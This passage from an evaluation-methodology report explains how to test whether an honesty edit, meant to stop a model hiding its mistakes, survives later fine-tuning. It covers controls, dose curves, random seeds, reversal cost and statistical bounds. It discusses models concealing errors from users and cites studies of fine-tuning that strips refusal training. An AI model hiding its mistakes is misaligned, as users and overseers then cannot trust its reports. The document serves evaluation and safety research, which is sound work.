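An edit may fade because of the editing method, or because this fine-tuning makes honesty hard to keep however the model acquired it. To distinguish these explanations, the developer could train another copy on demonstrations of honesty until it also hides 10 percent of its mistakes, then give it the same customer-service training. If this comparison model then hides 12 percent, its adjusted persistence is $(0.30 - 0.12)/0.30 = 0.6$, so honesty can last and the edit was unusually fragile. If it hides 20 percent, like the edited model, the later training is the more likely cause.

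The two models should start at the same level, because one that starts with more of the trait has more to lose.

*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) comes close to this design. It used two versions of Qwen3-32B released by Li and colleagues, one trained only on examples of good behavior and one trained first on documents about its intended values and then on such examples. After both went through the same harmless fine-tuning, the version trained on the documents kept the good behavior better. The fine-tuning used the model's own reasoning and aimed to preserve its abilities, so it probably changed the model less than training on a customer's data would.

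### Check ability and refusals

A model can hide fewer mistakes because it makes fewer, because it refuses difficult tasks, or because it has a habit that happens to score well. In the hint experiment, one version of Gemma answered D to 54 percent of multiple-choice questions that contained no hint. A model that always answers D will seem to resist every hint that points to A, B or C. When the hint came just after the answer options, hint-following appeared to drop by 54 percent in this version. Under a stricter count that allowed for its preference for D, the drop was 18 percent.

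For the honesty edit, the developer should count only cases in which the model made a mistake and had the information to notice it, and report refusals separately. The developer should also run the same general ability tests on all the models before and after fine-tuning. If the edited model loses much more ability than the control, a difference in honesty is hard to interpret.

*TAMPERBENCH* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of how well safety training withstands further training, accepts a result only if the model's score on a general knowledge test fell by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the training that made Qwen3-8B look most harmful also cut its knowledge score from 59 to 18 percent.

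### Measure inside the model before and after

If the edited model still behaves well after fine-tuning, the edit may still be responsible, or the new training may have produced the same behavior in another way. To find out which, the developer measures all the models along the direction for hiding mistakes, before and after fine-tuning, and tests whether steering along that direction has the same effect on behavior both times.

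The hint experiment included a test of this kind. Earlier work had found a small group of attention heads that carry hints to the answer. After the models had learned to resist hints, the researchers reset those heads to the values they had without a hint. This corrected 60 to 91 percent of the remaining errors, so the old mechanism was still in use and the training had mostly weakened its effect.

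An internal signal can also fade more slowly than the behavior. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) followed an owl-related trait through ten generations of models, each trained on data from the one before. Between the first and tenth generations, the share of answers showing the trait fell from 0.56 to 0.21. A probe's reading fell by only 0.11 to 0.18, depending on the layer, on a scale where the original model's reading is 1. A developer who tracked only the probe would have overestimated how often the model's answers still showed the trait.

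### Vary the dose

A dose curve shows how the edited model's lead over the control changes with the amount of later training. A single round of later training gives only one point on that curve. The developer needs several curves, each with a different share of training examples that oppose the edit. If the edit was meant to increase honesty, those examples might be conversations in which an assistant glosses over an error. The table continues the constructed example.

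| Fine-tuning steps | Lead, no opposing examples | Lead, 0.1 percent opposing | Lead, 1 percent opposing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 300 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 3,000 | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.01 |

The lead of 0.10 after customer-service training is the last entry in the middle column. If the developer had stopped at 300 steps, 90 percent of the effect would have remained after training on the same data. A useful summary is the dose that removes half of the lead. With 0.1 percent opposing examples, that dose is between 1,000 and 3,000 steps, and with no opposing examples the lead doesn't fall by half within the test.

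Each cell needs its own control, an unedited model given the same examples, because opposing examples change that model too. The total number of examples should also stay constant as the share of opposing examples rises. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, point out that with a fixed number of passes through the data, a larger dataset also means more training steps, so a tester can't tell whether the extra data or the extra steps caused a difference.

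Research on protecting safety training shows why the curves matter. Several methods aim to make a model's refusal of harmful requests hard to remove, and their developers usually tested them with a fixed amount of opposing training. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) continued the training and measured harmfulness and ability at 21 points along the way. They tested six methods on four models at three learning rates and compared them with an unprotected model each time. In all 72 runs with protected models, the model ended more harmful than it began, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one set of runs, the six protected versions of Llama 3.1 8B finished with harmfulness scores between 0.515 and 0.527, and the unprotected version finished at 0.528.

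One method kept harmfulness below 0.07 throughout on a model called Zephyr, but that version began with an ability score of 0.425, compared with 0.664 for the unprotected Zephyr. Zloczower and colleagues say they can't tell whether the protection would survive longer training. No curve can show what happens after its last measurement. In *Behavioral Convergence Without Representational Convergence* (2026), small image-recognition networks kept internal traces of their early training through 50,000 further updates, but the paper does not call those traces permanent.

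The strength of the opposing training can also reverse a test's verdict. Hossain and colleagues tuned one protective method against weak opposing training, with few steps and a small share of harmful examples. After that weak training, the protected Qwen3-8B scored 0.07 for harmfulness, compared with 0.56 when the method used its default settings. After full-strength training, every protected model in the comparison scored at least 0.82. The researchers had searched 40 training settings for the most damaging one, an approach that suits a claim about determined opponents. For a claim about ordinary customers, the developer should test a range of settings that customers would plausibly use.

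### Repeat the runs with different random seeds

A training run depends partly on chance, such as the random order of the examples. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the same models on the same harmless data with five random seeds, the numbers that determine these chance choices. In the most extreme case, a small Llama model then fulfilled 73 percent of unsafe requests with one seed and 82 percent with another.

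That 9-point gap is almost as large as the 10-point lead that remains in the constructed example. With one run per model, the developer couldn't tell whether the lead came from the edit or from the random seed. The variation can also be much smaller. When Glass and colleagues repeated one of their refusal runs five times, the refusal rate had a standard deviation of only about one percentage point. Nobody can know the size of this variation in advance, so the developer has to measure it.

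A reasonable design repeats both the edit and the later training with at least five seeds and calculates the edited model's lead over its control for each seed. The limited number of test cases also adds uncertainty. If each model made 300 mistakes in the tests, the 95 percent range for a lead of 0.10 would run from about 0.03 to 0.17, even without variation between runs. Adjusted persistence could then be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.6, so the developer couldn't rule out that the edit had kept half its effect.

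### Measure the cost of reversal

Two models can be equally honest but differ in how easily further training makes them dishonest. A persistence test should therefore compare the amount of training needed to restore the old disposition with the amount needed to produce it in a model that never had it. Suppose 200 examples are enough to make the edited model hide 40 percent of its mistakes again, while a model that had never hidden mistakes would need 4,000 to reach the same rate. The ratio is 0.05, which suggests that the edit suppressed the old disposition without removing it. A ratio near 1 would mean that the edited model takes about as much training to make dishonest as a model that never had the disposition.

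*Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) reports this comparison for abilities. Researchers trained one model to have a certain ability and another, the oracle, without it. Then they trained the first model to copy the oracle's outputs until the two behaved almost identically. When they tried to teach both models the ability, the first learned it quickly and the oracle slowly. A new network that had learned only by copying the oracle was also slow. Testing behavior alone would not have shown which model could still easily recover the ability.

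The result of a retraining test can depend on the data. *UNO* (2025) removed categories of pictures from image generators, briefly trained them on those pictures again and compared them with generators that had never seen the category. The edited generators recovered less of the category than the comparison generators did on handwritten digits, but more on photographs of faces. Each result comes from a single run.

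For dispositions, a suitable comparison model is hard to find. Almost any language model has read plenty of text in which people hide their mistakes, for example, so researchers can't use an existing one as the comparison. As rough substitutes, they could train small models on filtered text, or measure how much training it takes to instill an unrelated habit that seems about as hard to learn.

If a little training can reverse the edit, the developer should pay closer attention to opposing examples in later data. The edit may still last in practice, because ordinary training may never push the model back toward its old behavior.

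### What zero failures can show

Suppose a test finds no failures at all. If a model fails at a true rate $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ trials is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If a test finds no failures in $n$ independent trials, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/n$, where the 3 comes from $-\ln 0.05 \approx 2.996$. After 100 trials without a failure, the true rate could still be about 3 percent. A bound of 0.1 percent needs about 3,000 clean trials, and a bound of 0.01 percent needs about 30,000. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (2026) traces such bounds to statistical work from 1934 and 1983, but many published results still omit the information needed to calculate one. *Limits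 of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) points out that a reported rate of 0 percent may not mean zero failures if the number of trials and the rounding rule are missing. If it means none in 20, the exact upper bound is about 14 percent.

Comparing two models' failure rates is harder than putting an upper bound on one model's failure rate. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that about 3,700 prompts per model would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop in the failure rate from 1 percent to 0.5 percent.

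These formulas assume independent trials, but test prompts often come in families. If a model handles one request about a failed test honestly, it will probably handle 24 rewordings of it honestly too, so they add little information. A common correction divides the number of prompts by

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of prompts in each family and $\rho$ is the correlation between results within a family. With 3,000 prompts in families of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4. The test is then worth about 880 independent prompts, and the bound rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 percent. If every family always gave 25 identical results, the test would be worth only 120 prompts, with a bound of about 2.5 percent. Kaur warns that putting the reduced number into the formula is an approximation, and recommends a statistical model that includes the correlation directly.

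The report must also state what counts as a trial. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which reports harmful answers to 4 of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five answers to each prompt, 1,640 in total, but the card doesn't give the number of harmful answers, so readers can't calculate the share of answers that were harmful. Similarly, if a tester sends 100 prompts and adapts each to the last reply, the report should count them as one search, not 100 independent trials.

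A single search can still be informative if testers know how well it works. Suppose a search finds the old disposition in 90 percent of models known to have it and raises a false alarm in 10 percent of models known to lack it. When it finds nothing, the odds that the disposition is present fall by a factor of $0.9/0.1 = 9$. If the false alarm rate were 85 percent, the factor would be only $0.15/0.10 = 1.5$. The developer should therefore measure both rates by trying the search on models with and without a planted disposition.

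### Match the claim to the evidence

Gupta and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioral evidence shows what a model does in a given test. Functional evidence shows that the behavior has a consistent effect on something that matters, such as whether users are misled. Causal-mechanistic evidence shows why the behavior occurs, and it requires experiments that change the suspected cause and test other explanations. The table applies these levels to the honesty edit.

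| Claim | Level | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| The fine-tuned model hides 20 percent of its mistakes in these chats | Behavioral | A rate from the fixed battery, with its uncertainty |
| People who use the edited model catch more errors in time | Functional | A study with real users across varied tasks |
| The edit caused the lead that remains | Causal | Edited, unedited and neutrally edited models with the same later training and several seeds |
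| The edit still works through a certain direction | Causal, about the mechanism | Steering before and after the later training, with random directions for comparison |
| The model has honesty as a goal | Causal, about the model's aims | Behavior that the goal predicts correctly when the incentives and available means change |

A developer doesn't have to meet the levels in order. For example, the comparison in the third row can show that the edit caused the remaining lead without showing anything about how the network produces it. Gupta and colleagues also stress that weaker evidence can be enough for some decisions. One reproducible case of a model hiding a serious mistake is a good reason to monitor the model, even if nobody knows why it happened, but it would not justify saying that the model wants to deceive its users.

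### Which claims survive an incomplete test?

No finite test can cover every context, and adding more prompts of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. A model could pass a million test chats without files and still fail whenever a user attaches one. As Kaur explains, a clean result on one set of prompts puts no limit on failures in real use unless the tester has some reason to think the prompts resemble real use. Testing therefore can't establish that the old disposition is gone, but it can support several narrower claims.

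The developer can bound the failure rate for a population of requests, such as last month's customer conversations, by testing the model on a random sample of them. Prompts that testers chose because they seemed interesting don't provide such a bound. The bound applies to later conversations only as long as customers keep using the model in much the same way.

A test can also sample contexts instead of individual prompts. Suppose outsiders compile a long list of situations that call for honesty, choose 59 at random, and find that the edit still works in every one. The developer can then say with 95 percent confidence that it works in at least 95 percent of the situations on the list. Thousands of prompts from five familiar contexts could not support such a broad claim. The claim still depends on the quality of the list and on running enough tests in each situation to be sure of the result.

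*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) gives a method for bounding the probability that the next session will contain a type of failure that testing has not yet found. The method updates the bound after each session, and the bound remains valid whenever the tester decides to stop. The researchers checked the method by repeatedly drawing 3,000 sessions from a collection of 4,961 coding sessions, for which they could calculate the true probability. Like the other bounds, this one applies only to the population the sessions came from, so it doesn't cover kinds of use missing from that population.

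The comparison with a control also supports the claim that the edited model kept a certain lead over an unedited one under the tested amounts and kinds of later training. The claim covers only those conditions, so if someone trains the model for longer, or on data with a larger share of opposing examples, the developer has to run the battery of tests again.
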